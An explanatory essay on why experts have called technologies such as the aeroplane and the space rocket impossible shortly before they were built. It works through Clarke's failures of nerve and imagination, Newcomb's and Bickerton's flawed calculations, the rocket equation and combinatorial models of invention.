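# Why some technologies are called impossible until they become routine: invention, combination and forecasting

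## What the argument says

Experts have repeatedly declared a technology impossible, or centuries away, not long before somebody built it. They said this about the aeroplane, electric light in the home and the space rocket, and they were often leading authorities. One explanation is that the parts of these machines already existed when the experts spoke. On this view, the remaining work was engineering, which people can plan and roughly date, but the experts thought it required a further discovery. If this is right, anyone who can list the parts of a future technology and check which of them exist can make some estimate of when it will arrive.

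Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who proposed the communications satellite in 1945, gave these errors their best-known names. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he divides them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the expert handles the available facts correctly, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the expert does not admit that it might exist. Arsov (2025) reproduces long extracts from the book in *Quotes*.

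One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is the response to the light bulb. In 1878 gas shares fell on the news that Thomas Edison was working on an incandescent lamp, and the British Parliament set up a committee to look into it, whose expert witnesses dismissed the idea. Sir William Preece, engineer-in-chief of the Post Office, called the "subdivision" of the electric light (splitting one current among many small lamps) an *ignis fatuus*, or will-o'-the-wisp. Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical make-up of the stars. Scientists later learned it by analysing starlight with the spectroscope, an invention Clarke does not blame Comte for failing to imagine.

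The Comte case is clear, but the Preece case is less so, because Clarke does not show which facts the witnesses had, so it is hard to say whether they lacked nerve or information. The same problem affects Clarke's First Law, which he drew from the physicist Ernest Rutherford's mockery of atomic power in the years before fission. The law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". It is partly a joke (Clarke adds that in physics "elderly" means over thirty). It is also a generalisation from a collection of mistakes, since nobody collects the cases in which scientists were right to call something impossible, as they have long been about perpetual motion.

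### The steps

The argument treats failure of nerve as the usual case and turns it into a method of forecasting. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. A capability needs certain components, and cannot exist while any of them is missing.
2. Each component arrives at some time.
3. Once all of them exist, combining them is a task that skilled people can plan.
4. Planned work takes a time that people can estimate within limits, so they can roughly date the arrival of the capability.
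5. A forecast that treats the capability as a bolt from the blue, as likely in one year as in the next, is therefore wrong.

A little notation helps to show where the weight rests. Suppose component *i* arrives at time *Tᵢ*, and joining the components takes a further time *D*. Then the capability arrives at

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*) + *D*.

A technology can arrive no earlier than its last component, and *D* is the delay after that. A forecaster who knows that all the components exist only has to estimate *D*.

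*D* includes both the technical work and the wait until somebody wants the technology enough to pay for it. Clarke wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough". This is nearly empty as a prediction, since one can always say that a machine that never came wasn't desired enough, but the condition matters a good deal for dates. Physicists started the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, about four years after the discovery of fission, and Clarke guessed that without the war, harnessing atomic energy might have taken most of a century.

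### A device taken apart

The Global Positioning System (GPS), an example from W. Brian Arthur's *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), helps define the terms in these steps. Phones and cars use this satellite network to find their position. The satellites send out timed radio signals. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for the error of its own cheap clock. The timing must be extremely accurate, because an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

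A *capability* is something a technology can do, stated precisely enough that one can tell whether anybody has achieved it. "Giving the position of a hand-held receiver, anywhere outdoors, to within ten metres" meets this definition, but "better navigation" is too vague. A *component* is a device, material, method or established fact that the new technology uses as a part. For satellite navigation, Arthur lists satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. The list should also include the physics, such as the constant speed of light. A *combination*, or recombination, joins existing components so that together they do something none of them does alone. Finding a position requires both the time from atomic clocks and the signals from radios, along with satellites to carry them and a chip to do the calculations.

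*Engineering* is work towards a stated capability by methods that people already expect to suffice, though cost, time and reliability are still open questions. *Integration* means making the components function together reliably enough for use. Here it includes keeping the clocks in step, which is hard because relativity makes clocks in those orbits gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels about 11 kilometres in that time. A *discovery* is a finding of a previously unknown fact or effect of nature. An *invention* is a step that a skilled person could not have planned from the knowledge of the time, whether it rests on a discovery or on an unexpected combination.

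A combination may therefore be engineering or invention, depending on whether skilled people could have planned it. According to Step 3, it will be engineering once all its components are available. The word "combination" does not itself imply this, and most of the dispute over the argument is about how often it is true.

A list of the positioning system's parts also leaves out how hard some of them were to foresee. Clarke drew up two columns, one of things that nobody had foreseen much in advance and the other of things that people had imagined for centuries. Spaceships, which are closely related to satellites, are among the expected, while radio, transistors, relativity and atomic clocks are among the unexpected. A ship's navigator in 1850 would have wanted this capability, but no engineer of his day could have written down what it would take, so the argument can start only after the discoveries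 have been made.

### Possible, missing, due

People who call a technology impossible tend to run three questions together: whether it is physically possible, what is still missing, and when it will come. Vannevar Bush, who had led the American scientific war effort, touched on all three in December 1945, when he testified to a Senate committee about the prospect of a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city. He called it "impossible for many years", said that he did not think anyone in the world knew how to do it, and felt confident that nobody would for a very long time. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (Fabius Maximus, 2017) reprints the testimony from Clarke's first chapter.

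Bush called the rocket impossible "for many years," but no law of physics ruled it out, and "for many years" was only a prediction about timing. No one had yet built a rocket large enough to carry the bomb, and Clarke thought anyone who knew the bomb's weight could have worked out the size required. The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2, the largest rocket of the war. This calculation covers only lifting the bomb. Bush had also asked for precise aim, and Clarke says nothing about how hard the guidance was. The Soviet Union built a rocket of the necessary size and used it to put Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

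Bush said such a rocket was "many years" away, and it took twelve, so his timing was roughly right. His worse mistake was telling the public it could leave the rocket out of its thinking. A roughly correct forecast of when something will happen can still do harm if it is phrased as a forecast of whether it will happen. According to Clarke, the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade.

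Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, worked out the principles of an automatic calculating machine early in the nineteenth century but never finished building it. In *Arthur C. Clarke*, Fabius Maximus reprints Clarke's explanation that the machine would have worked, but the precision engineering needed for its cogs and gears did not yet exist. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer wrote that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. The biographer was right that the machine was physically possible, but he wrongly assumed that the engineering it needed would never exist.

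Clarke mostly avoided predicting dates. "My only concern is with what, not with when," he wrote in the introduction to the 1999 edition, as quoted in Arsov's extracts. In the chapter on transport, he said of the self-driving car that "already we have the basic elements required", because radar obstacle detectors, electronic road signs and automatic spacing existed, but he would not say how long the car would take. He was less careful in a talk of about 1970 on life in the year 2001. He named contact with extraterrestrials and ultra-intelligent machines as two developments that were certain to happen though "nobody knows when", then said a few sentences later that the machines would probably arrive by 2001. Someone who is confident that a thing will happen can easily start predicting when, even after saying that nobody knows.

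### Two ways to fail

In the notation above, the argument can fail at either term. One of the *Tᵢ* may belong to a fact that nobody has discovered. The forecaster's list then has no entry for that component, yet it looks complete. Rutherford was in this position over atomic power, since he had no reason to include a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. Penicillin is a less extreme case. Arthur points out in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that a usable drug required existing methods for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance in a mould. But until Alexander Fleming noticed that the mould killed bacteria, nobody had a reason to apply those methods to it.

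The other weak term is *D*. All the components may exist before anyone knows how to combine them. In the early 1900s the American inventor Lee de Forest put a third electrode into a vacuum tube, hoping that it would amplify faint radio signals, but it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, finally made a working amplifier by combining the tube with other existing circuit parts. Broadcasting and the first electronic computers followed from that tube. An observer in 1910 could have correctly listed every component of an amplifier as available and still have had little idea whether the remaining work would take one year or thirty.

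While the tube still failed to amplify, he also could not have told from the list whether it needed a better circuit or an undiscovered effect. Before the problem is solved, a combination that is hard to get working looks much like a missing discovery from the outside. Several people solved the problem at nearly the same time, which supports the argument by suggesting that the invention was ready to be made, but that evidence came only when they succeeded.

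### Where the idea comes from

The claim that new things are old things rearranged is much older than its use in forecasting. The economist Joseph Schumpeter put it at the centre of *The Theory of Economic Development*, first published in German in 1911. He wrote that to produce "means to combine materials and forces within our reach", and that development consists in carrying out "new combinations" that arrive in jumps. He listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry. He added that a new method need not rest on a new scientific discovery. The phrase "new combinations" may have an earlier source, since *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (2012) traces it to Karl Marx.

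Schumpeter was interested in who carries out a combination and how they finance it. Newcomers, rather than the owners of stage-coaches, generally built the railways, and they had to bid labour and materials away from existing uses, usually on credit. The availability of all the components is therefore not enough to date a technology's arrival, because the people who own them may not want to combine them.

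The American sociologist William F. Ogburn moved the idea from business to invention itself. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarises his view that inventions mainly recombine or modify elements a culture already has. In this view, mental ability stays nearly constant while the stock of earlier inventions grows, so there is "a certain inevitability about invention". His evidence was a long list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

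Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, gave the idea its fullest modern form in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Aronson (2010), reviewing the book, places him on Schumpeter's side. For Arthur, every component is itself a technology with components of its own, and each new technology can become a part of later ones. He also includes discovery, which the slogan about old parts leaves out. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) writes that technologies every so often capture newly discovered phenomena, which supply further building blocks. Radar, for example, needed the reflection of radio waves from metal. Other machines, such as the jet engine, need no new phenomenon. According to *An -ology of technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the jet engine harnesses Newton's third law and the Bernoulli effect, both of which had been in the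 textbooks for some two centuries. Its builders had to wait for compressors, gas turbines and accurate machine tools.

Arthur claims that existing technologies "always" make every novel one possible. This is a claim about a technology's ancestry, which one can trace only once the technology exists. Arthur also says that all future technologies will derive from present ones, "though we cannot say exactly how". His work, and that of Ogburn and Schumpeter before him, can support steps 1 and 2 of the argument. Steps 3 and 4 require knowing how a new technology will derive from existing ones, and a forecaster has to work that out separately for each technology.

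## How feasible machines were shown to be impossible

Most famous dismissals of new machines are a sentence or two long, so there is little to learn from them. But a few experts published their full reasoning, including the arithmetic, so readers can look for the mistake. The astronomer Simon Newcomb did this for the aeroplane, and the chemist A. W. Bickerton did it for the Moon rocket. Both started from laws of nature that physicists still accept.

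### Newcomb's scaling law

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, Newcomb argued that carrying even one man through the air at will would take "some new metal or some new force". He returned to the subject in the Independent, a New York weekly, on 22 October 1903, two weeks after the flying machine of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac at its first trial. In 1906, a year after the Wright brothers had flown 24 miles without landing, Newcomb reprinted most of the 1903 article, with pieces of the older one, as the last chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. There he declared that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine in which men would fly long distances, and he thought the demonstration of this was about as complete as a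 physical demonstration can be.

Newcomb made the same distinction between discovery and invention that the argument about existing parts depends on. He wrote that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention". In a passage from the 1903 article, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he thought it quite likely that natural forces discovered in the twentieth century would carry people between continents faster than any bird. But he denied that anyone could do this with steel, cloth, wire and the engines of his day.

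Newcomb's main argument against flying machines was based on a law of scaling. If a machine is doubled in length, breadth and thickness, its volume and weight increase eightfold (2³), but its wing area increases only fourfold (2²). Newcomb asks the reader to imagine a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case that can fly round a room carrying a button. A copy twice the size may carry two or three buttons, he says, but not more than four, because the total weight "can only be quadrupled". After a few more doublings, the machine will not lift itself.

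The cubes and squares are right. The mistake is in "can only be quadrupled", which is true only if the larger machine flies no faster than the smaller one. The lift on a wing is roughly

*L* = ½ *ρ* *v*² *S* *C*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. The larger machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so *v*² has to double and the speed has to rise by √2, or about 1.4 times. Power is force times speed. If the shape and tilt stay the same, the drag goes up with the weight, eight times, and the engine must supply 8 × 1.4, or about 11 times the power. So a large machine has to fly faster than a small one and needs more power for its weight. Nothing in the law stops it from flying. Newcomb knew that speed mattered, too, since earlier in the same chapter he explains that for any given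 tilt there is a speed at which a plane will bear "any required weight".

Newcomb's argument still contains a real limit. He reckoned that doubling an engine's size gives more than four times the power but less than eight, while a machine of twice the size needs eleven times the power. If one design is doubled repeatedly, its engine will eventually be too weak. Whether that happens before the machine is big enough to carry a man depends on the actual figures, which Newcomb did not supply. He asked how many enlargements it would take but did not answer.

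Chanute (1904), a survey by the American engineer Octave Chanute, gives a rough figure of 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower for the weight that powered models had sustained. A scaled-up copy of such a model, five times as long, would weigh 125 times as much and fly √5, or 2.2, times as fast, so each horsepower would support only 13 to 25 pounds. The French inventor Clément Ader's 1897 steam engine weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower. Such an engine would take up 28 to 52 per cent of the total weight, leaving the rest for the frame and pilot. That margin is tight, but Newcomb's law alone does not show that the machine is impossible.

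A larger machine also did not have to be an exact copy of a smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could change the model as it grew, in effect multiplying small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb granted that this was "quite true", said that he meant his law only for machines "on the same model throughout", and then joked about humming-birds carrying an excursion party. But by the end of the chapter he had dropped that restriction and was writing about every possible combination.

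His 1901 article hints at the design he had in mind. He wished for a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Such a metal would be slightly less dense than aluminium, and no ordinary metal is that stiff at that thickness. But a wing can get its stiffness from its structure. Chanute, who had spent his career on railways and bridges, made gliders with two light surfaces, one above the other, and braced them with struts and wires like a bridge truss. The Wrights built their wings in much the same way, from wood and muslin.

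Newcomb's question about landing has a similar fault. His example is a plane ten feet square, which he thought would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet a second to bear a man, and he asks, "How is he ever going to stop?" The question is reasonable for so small a wing, but Chanute expected larger wings and a speed of 20 to 40 miles an hour, or 30 to 60 feet a second. He had also described how a bird tilts its wings back just before touching down, which gives it more lift at low speed while the drag slows it. Newcomb had considered tilting the plane and objected that this would increase the resistance, but resistance helps a pilot who is trying to stop.

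### Ten problems in place of one

Chanute's description of the bird comes from *Conclusion* (1894), the last chapter of his book *Progress in Flying Machines*, which had been in print for seven years when Newcomb first wrote. Chanute had gone through the failures one by one and found so many different causes that he divided flight into ten problems: the supporting power of air, the motor, the propeller, the type of apparatus, surface area, materials, balance, steering, starting and landing. He then reported the progress made on each.

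He also calculated how heavy the motor could be, which Newcomb had not done. He estimated that a fixed-wing machine could sustain 100 pounds per horsepower and spare half of that for the motor, so the motor could weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower. Flapping wings would allow only 25 pounds and lifting screws 15, which is one reason he recommended fixed wings. In 1890 the lightest steam engines in use were too heavy, at 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1894 Lawrence Hargrave in Australia had one of 10.7 pounds per horsepower and Hiram Maxim in England had one of 8. The estimate that a machine could sustain 100 pounds per horsepower turned out to be optimistic, but Maxim's engine was light enough even at the 30 to 55 pounds given in Chanute's later survey.

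Chanute also knew the law of cubes and squares but was not sure what limit it would set. He concluded from it that experimenters should build the smallest machine that could carry one man. He judged that none of the ten problems could still be called insuperable. The hardest one left was balance, because almost every practical trial had failed for lack of it. In another paper, Chanute added that fitting a motor to a full-sized machine would be premature until somebody solved that problem.

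Evans's essay on predicting technology, *Not even wrong*, describes an article in which Maxim claimed to have had everything about flight working except the engine, because he could not make a steam engine light enough. His 1894 trial makes this hard to accept. According to Chanute, the machine weighed 8,000 pounds, had 363 horsepower, and ran on rails with an upper track to hold it down. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight, and on the last run the lift tore up about 100 feet of the upper track. Nine years before Newcomb asked whether a machine of any size could support a human being, one weighing more than three tons had lifted itself, though its short flight exposed poor stability.

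Langley's experience suggests the same thing. His assistant Charles Manly built a petrol engine of 52 horsepower, but the machine still went into the river twice, in October and December 1903. The engine the Wrights used nine days after the second failure gave about 12 horsepower. It weighed roughly 15 pounds per horsepower, nearly twice Maxim's figure, though a steam engine also has to carry water. If the engine had been the only missing component, Maxim or Langley should have flown first. This matters for anyone who forecasts from lists of missing parts, because even Maxim, who knew the work first-hand, seems to have named the wrong part.

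The Wrights began with balance, as Chanute had advised. Between 1900 and 1903 they made thousands of glides, adding a motor only when they had almost complete command of the glider. They put a rudder in front and twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. The pilot lay flat, which by Wilbur Wright's account in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, reprinted by HackerNoon, cut the area his body presented to the wind from five square feet to one and saved half a horsepower. They found no suitable motor on the market, so they built one, and they designed a better propeller. None of this required a new metal or a new force, but not all of it was routine engineering. Chanute's list included balance, but he hoped for a machine that would right itself, whereas the Wrights built one that a trained pilot had to balance continuously.

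The flights of December 1903 did not strictly contradict Newcomb, who had spoken of long distances, but later flights did. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes Newcomb's "demonstration" in its report of Harry Atwood's 1911 flight between the two cities.

### The explosive and the rocket

Bickerton, who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, argued against a shot to the Moon in a 1926 paper, and Clarke quotes the main passage in *Profiles of the Future*. Bickerton reasoned that a projectile must reach about 7 miles (11.2 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth, and that a gram moving at that speed has about 15,000 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which he called our most violent explosive, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that it could not lift even itself out of the Earth's gravity, let alone a load.

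Both figures are sound. The energy of a moving gram is ½*v*², which at 11.2 kilometres a second does come to about 15,000 calories. But Bickerton compares the energy in a gram of fuel with the energy that a gram needs to escape, as if they had to be the same gram. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves it behind as gas, so many grams of fuel can give up their energy to one gram of payload. A passage on leaving the Earth that Arsov (2015) reproduces sets out the choice. A body can climb slowly under continuous force, which wastes a great deal of energy, or it can receive its speed at the start and then coast. (Clarke also objected to the choice of nitroglycerine. Kerosene burning in liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight, and violence is no use to a rocket.)

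How much fuel this takes follows from the conservation of momentum. Suppose a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass of gas *dm* backwards at speed *u*, measured from the rocket. The rocket then gains a little speed *dv*, with *m dv* = *u dm*. Adding up these gains from the starting mass *m*₀ to the final mass *m*₁ gives the rocket equation,

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or *m*₀/*m*₁ = *e*^(*v*/*u*).

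If a rocket burning Bickerton's own explosive, nitroglycerine, could turn all 1,500 calories in each gram into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and the mass ratio for escape would be about 24. For each gram that escaped, 23 grams of nitroglycerine would burn and release about 34,000 calories, more than twice what that gram needs. The rest would go into the exhaust. No real engine is that efficient, and nitroglycerine would be a dangerous fuel, but Bickerton's conclusion does not follow from his figures.

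The exponential makes the result extremely sensitive to the exhaust speed. The American physicist Robert Goddard measured about 1,000 feet a second for ordinary powder rockets, which turned only 2 per cent of the powder's heat into motion of the gas (Goddard, 1919). He then tested a steel chamber with a better nozzle and got nearly 8,000 feet a second. Time's *Rockets*, a news story from before the Second World War, gives 3,000 to 4,000 feet a second for the rockets of its day. The table compares these speeds with two round figures for later engines. It ignores air resistance and gravity during the burn, which make the real requirement higher.

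| Rocket | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Starting mass per tonne that reaches 11.2 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary powder rocket (Goddard) | 0.3 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ tonnes |
| Pre-war rockets (Time) | 0.9 to 1.2 | about 10,000 to 210,000 tonnes |
| Goddard's improved chamber | 2.4 | about 100 tonnes |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3.0 | about 42 tonnes |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4.5 | about 12 tonnes |

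Someone who knew only powder rockets would have been right to say that none could leave the Earth. But by 1919, seven years before Bickerton's paper, Goddard had already reduced the estimated size of the rocket needed from absurd to very large.

A single rocket still cannot reach a mass ratio of 42. If the tanks and engines make up a tenth of its loaded weight, the ratio cannot exceed 10 even with no payload. Rocket designers solve this by dropping the empty parts on the way. Harper (1946), in *Dawn of the Space Age*, describes a "carrier" rocket that falls back once it has done its work, and notes that orbiting the Earth is a far simpler goal than escaping it. Mass ratios multiply from stage to stage, so three stages of about 3.5 each make 42. With the same allowance for tanks and engines, that requires roughly 110 tonnes on the ground for each tonne that escapes. Such a rocket is big, but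 people could estimate its cost and argue about whether it was worth having. Time's *Interplanetary Travel*, written just after the war, fairly described pre-war energy sources as barely enough, even in theory.

In May 1946 Project RAND, a study group that the US Army Air Forces had set up at the Douglas Aircraft Company, finished a preliminary design for a satellite. The design called for a multistage rocket with a payload of 500 pounds, which the group estimated would take about five years and $150 million. Nobody ordered it. The first satellite, the Soviet Sputnik, was launched in October 1957, about six years after RAND's projected date.

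In January 1956, when that design was almost ten years old, the astronomer Richard Woolley arrived in London to become Astronomer Royal and told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge", even though the American government had announced a satellite programme the previous summer. According to reports at the time, he said that nobody would ever put up the money and that telescopes would teach us more for the same sum. His remark usually appears in lists of scientific blunders, but it was mostly a mistaken judgement about what people would pay for, which calculating mass ratios would not have corrected.

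### Where the arguments go wrong

Newcomb and Bickerton each did the calculations for one design and applied the result to all designs. Critics of space travel often did the same, usually over some detail of the flight. One objection to Goddard's Moon rocket was that friction would keep it red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. The reply in Scientific American was that this assumed a high speed all the way up through air as dense as at sea level. Goddard had chosen the speed at each height to minimise the starting mass, and his rocket stayed below 2,000 feet a second for the first twenty miles, where the air is thick. A later sceptic named Porter, whose views Time reported, granted that space travel was "sound enough" in principle but worried that an error of five feet a second at launch would matter too much on the way to the Moon. His worry was reasonable for a ship that can only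 aim once and then coast, but spacecraft now correct their course on the way.

The second habit is to treat a component's current performance as permanent. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, from March 1869, is an odd case because it began by noting that one component, the engine, had just improved. John Stringfellow had won a £100 prize in London with a steam engine that delivered one horsepower and weighed only 16 pounds without water and fuel. The article accepted that this seemed to solve the engine problem. But it argued that the wings would need a material as light and strong as a goose quill, and concluded that until such materials were found "man will not fly".

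Newcomb also left the petrol engine off his list of engines. In 1903 he was still writing of electricity and steam, although Count Zeppelin had flown an airship with petrol engines in 1900 and Alberto Santos-Dumont had circled the Eiffel Tower in a petrol-powered airship in 1901. Chanute was optimistic about flight but made the same kind of mistake. He expected flying machines to seldom carry more than three to ten passengers, because he applied the law of cubes and squares to the structures and engines he knew.

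People also read failed attempts as proof of impossibility. Newcomb thought it "a very fair deduction" that the landing problem was insurmountable, partly because every attempt to solve it had failed and partly because Maxim had not followed up his experiment. The New York Times went further after Langley's first failure. Its editorial of 9 October 1903, quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, opened with the "ridiculous fiasco" on the Potomac. According to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), the newspaper then reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings ten thousand, mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one million to ten million years.

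The Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer was mainly being sarcastic, and he never explained why engineers should take a hundred or a thousand times longer than birds to develop flight. But his sarcasm did contain an argument, which applied the speed of evolution, a process with no aim, to people who were trying to build something. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recalls that on 10 December, after Langley's second failure, the paper advised him to stop wasting his time and money.

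A failed attempt is some evidence that a thing is impossible, but how much depends on how likely the attempt was to fail even if the thing was feasible. If someone in 1903 gave human flight even odds of being feasible with the means of the day, and thought any single attempt by Maxim, Ader or Langley had a 90 per cent chance of failing even if it was, three failures would lower the probability of feasibility from 50 per cent to about 42 (0.9³ is 0.73, and 0.73 divided by 1.73 is 0.42). These figures are illustrative, but 90 per cent seems fair for machines whose designers had barely practised flying. Chanute thought that Langley's failures came from the launching gear and did not prove the machine worthless. He noted, however, that it seemed to be an enlargement of Langley's successful models, which would have made it very frail, so the effect described by Newcomb's law probably did weaken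 this machine.

### Verdicts that were right

Like Clarke's First Law, all this evidence comes from a collection of mistakes. Newcomb and Bickerton are famous because they were wrong, and we cannot work out from a list of errors, however long, what share of such verdicts are wrong. The lists are also unreliable. According to Today in Science History, there is no known source for the most quotable line attributed to Newcomb, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

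Newcomb's writings make a small sample that nobody picked for its mistakes. People remember his verdict against flying machines, but the same two pieces contain three others, all of them right. He says that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses, which mathematicians had proved. He ridicules a scheme, paid for by Congress, to bring down rain in Texas with dynamite, because rain needs a current of moist air from far away and explosions can no more supply that than they can raise the tide in New York Harbor. He also rejects a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell.

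Evans argues that neither side of this quarrel can predict the future just by saying "that doesn't work" or "people always say that". A prediction needs a theory of why the technology will or won't improve. This seems right, and Newcomb's hollow balloon is a good example of a case where such a theory shows that it won't.

For the balloon to float, the shell must weigh less than the air it displaces. For a sphere of radius *R* and thickness *t*, *t*/*R* must therefore be below *ρ*(air)/3*ρ*(shell), which is about 1/6,300 for aluminium. The pressure at which a thin sphere buckles depends on the stiffness of the metal and on the same ratio *t*/*R*. A perfect aluminium sphere just thin enough to float would collapse at about 2 per cent of atmospheric pressure, and a steel one at less than 1 per cent.

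The result does not depend on radius or speed, so changing the balloon's size or speed does not help. Newcomb's argument against the aeroplane left the designer free to change the speed, size and structure, whereas here the designer can change almost nothing. Even the best common metal falls short of the requirement by a factor of fifty. Newcomb also stated the condition correctly when he said that "no known substance" would do. A much stiffer and lighter material, or a layered wall, would require a new calculation.

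The case against perpetual motion is stronger, because conservation of energy applies to a machine whatever its parts are. A physicist can reject the design without finding the flaw in its mechanism. Bickerton also relied on conservation of energy, but he went wrong because he did not account for the burnt fuel. The law can rule out a design only when the calculation includes everything that enters and leaves the machine.

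A long record of failure can also be reasonable evidence that something is impossible, if the attempts were good. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to the three old geometrical problems that Newcomb later compared with flight. Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible, and the general law of conservation of energy was still about seventy years away. But the academicians had seen many attempts and knew enough mechanics and geometry to explain why each one failed, whereas Newcomb could not explain the failures of Maxim and Langley.

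Evans's own example of a sound verdict is the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack that lifted one person for 21 seconds in the early 1960s. It used almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have taken nearly two tonnes, more than anyone could carry. Engineers could work this out in 1962, without hindsight. But the calculation assumes that the pack carries everything it expels downwards. Small jet engines draw most of that mass from the surrounding air, and people have since flown on them for several minutes at a time.

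## How new technologies are made from existing ones

A small jet engine is useful for more than jet packs, since designers can try it with every airframe, fuel tank and controller they already have. Each new part adds many possible machines, so the number of possible machines grows quickly as new parts are invented.

### Counting combinations

Ten parts make 45 different pairs, and twenty parts make 190, about four times as many. If a device can use any number of parts, the count rises much faster. Each part is either in the device or out of it, so *n* parts have 2ⁿ possible combinations, about a thousand for ten parts and about a million for twenty.

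Nearly all of these groups are useless, and even a useful group is only a list of parts until somebody works out how to connect them, as with de Forest's amplifier.

A particular capability is less likely to be achieved if it needs more parts. Suppose it needs four, and a forecaster gives each the same probability, p, of being good enough by a certain year. If the parts are independent, the probability that all four will be ready by then is p⁴.

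| Chance that each part is ready | All of 2 parts | All of 4 parts | All of 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 35% |

If a device needs four independent parts to work, raising each part's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance that the whole device works from 6 to 41 per cent. Someone who followed only one of the parts would see steady progress and could miss how much closer the device had come. A technology can therefore seem far off and then close without any breakthrough.

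The same arithmetic shows how optimists can overestimate the chance of an invention. Someone reading Chanute in 1894 who gave each of his ten problems of flight a 90 per cent chance of being solved by some date should have given the aeroplane only a 35 per cent chance by then.

These figures depend heavily on the parts being independent, which they often are not. One war or one large customer may lead to funding for all of them. In the extreme case, a single event decides whether all four parts succeed or fail. If each part then has a 50 per cent chance, the whole also has a 50 per cent chance, rather than 6 per cent.

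### More ideas than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of economic growth on counting possible pairs of ideas. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats new ideas as crosses between old ones, like new plants bred from existing varieties. Researchers pair up ideas, and each successful pair produces a new idea that can be paired with others. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so if a fixed share of pairs succeeded, knowledge would grow faster than exponentially.

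But somebody has to work on each pair to find out whether it is any good. A laboratory that could test 5,000 pairs a year would need about a year to test every pair from a hundred ideas, and about a century for a thousand ideas. *Recombinant Growth* therefore concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn the many potential ones into usable form.

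Weitzman's model poses a problem for the argument that a technology is due once its parts exist. In the model, a very large number of combinations have parts that all exist, and most of these combinations are not tried right away. The delay *D* after the last component arrives then depends on when somebody chooses to work on a given combination. The model can't predict when that will happen, because it includes the number of ideas but not their content.

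Progress can also grow much more slowly than the number of possible combinations. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes growth in its subtitle as "a combinatorial march down an exponential tail". If every combination of ingredients is a recipe, and recipes become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in quality, then the best of *N* recipes has a quality of roughly ln *N*. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ recipes, and ln 2ⁿ is about 0.69*n*, so the quality of the best recipe rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from ten ingredients to twenty multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand but only about doubles the quality of the best one.

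### Circuits built from circuits

W. Brian Arthur tested his account of technology by simulating it. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, he points out that a computer could hardly work out whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in air, would do anything useful. He and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak therefore used logic circuits, whose behaviour can be stated exactly.

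The experiment in Arthur and Polak (2004), *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, usually starts with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. The experimenters also give the program a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers. At each step, the program picks up to twelve existing components and wires them together at random. If the resulting circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job with fewer components, the program keeps it as a component for later steps.

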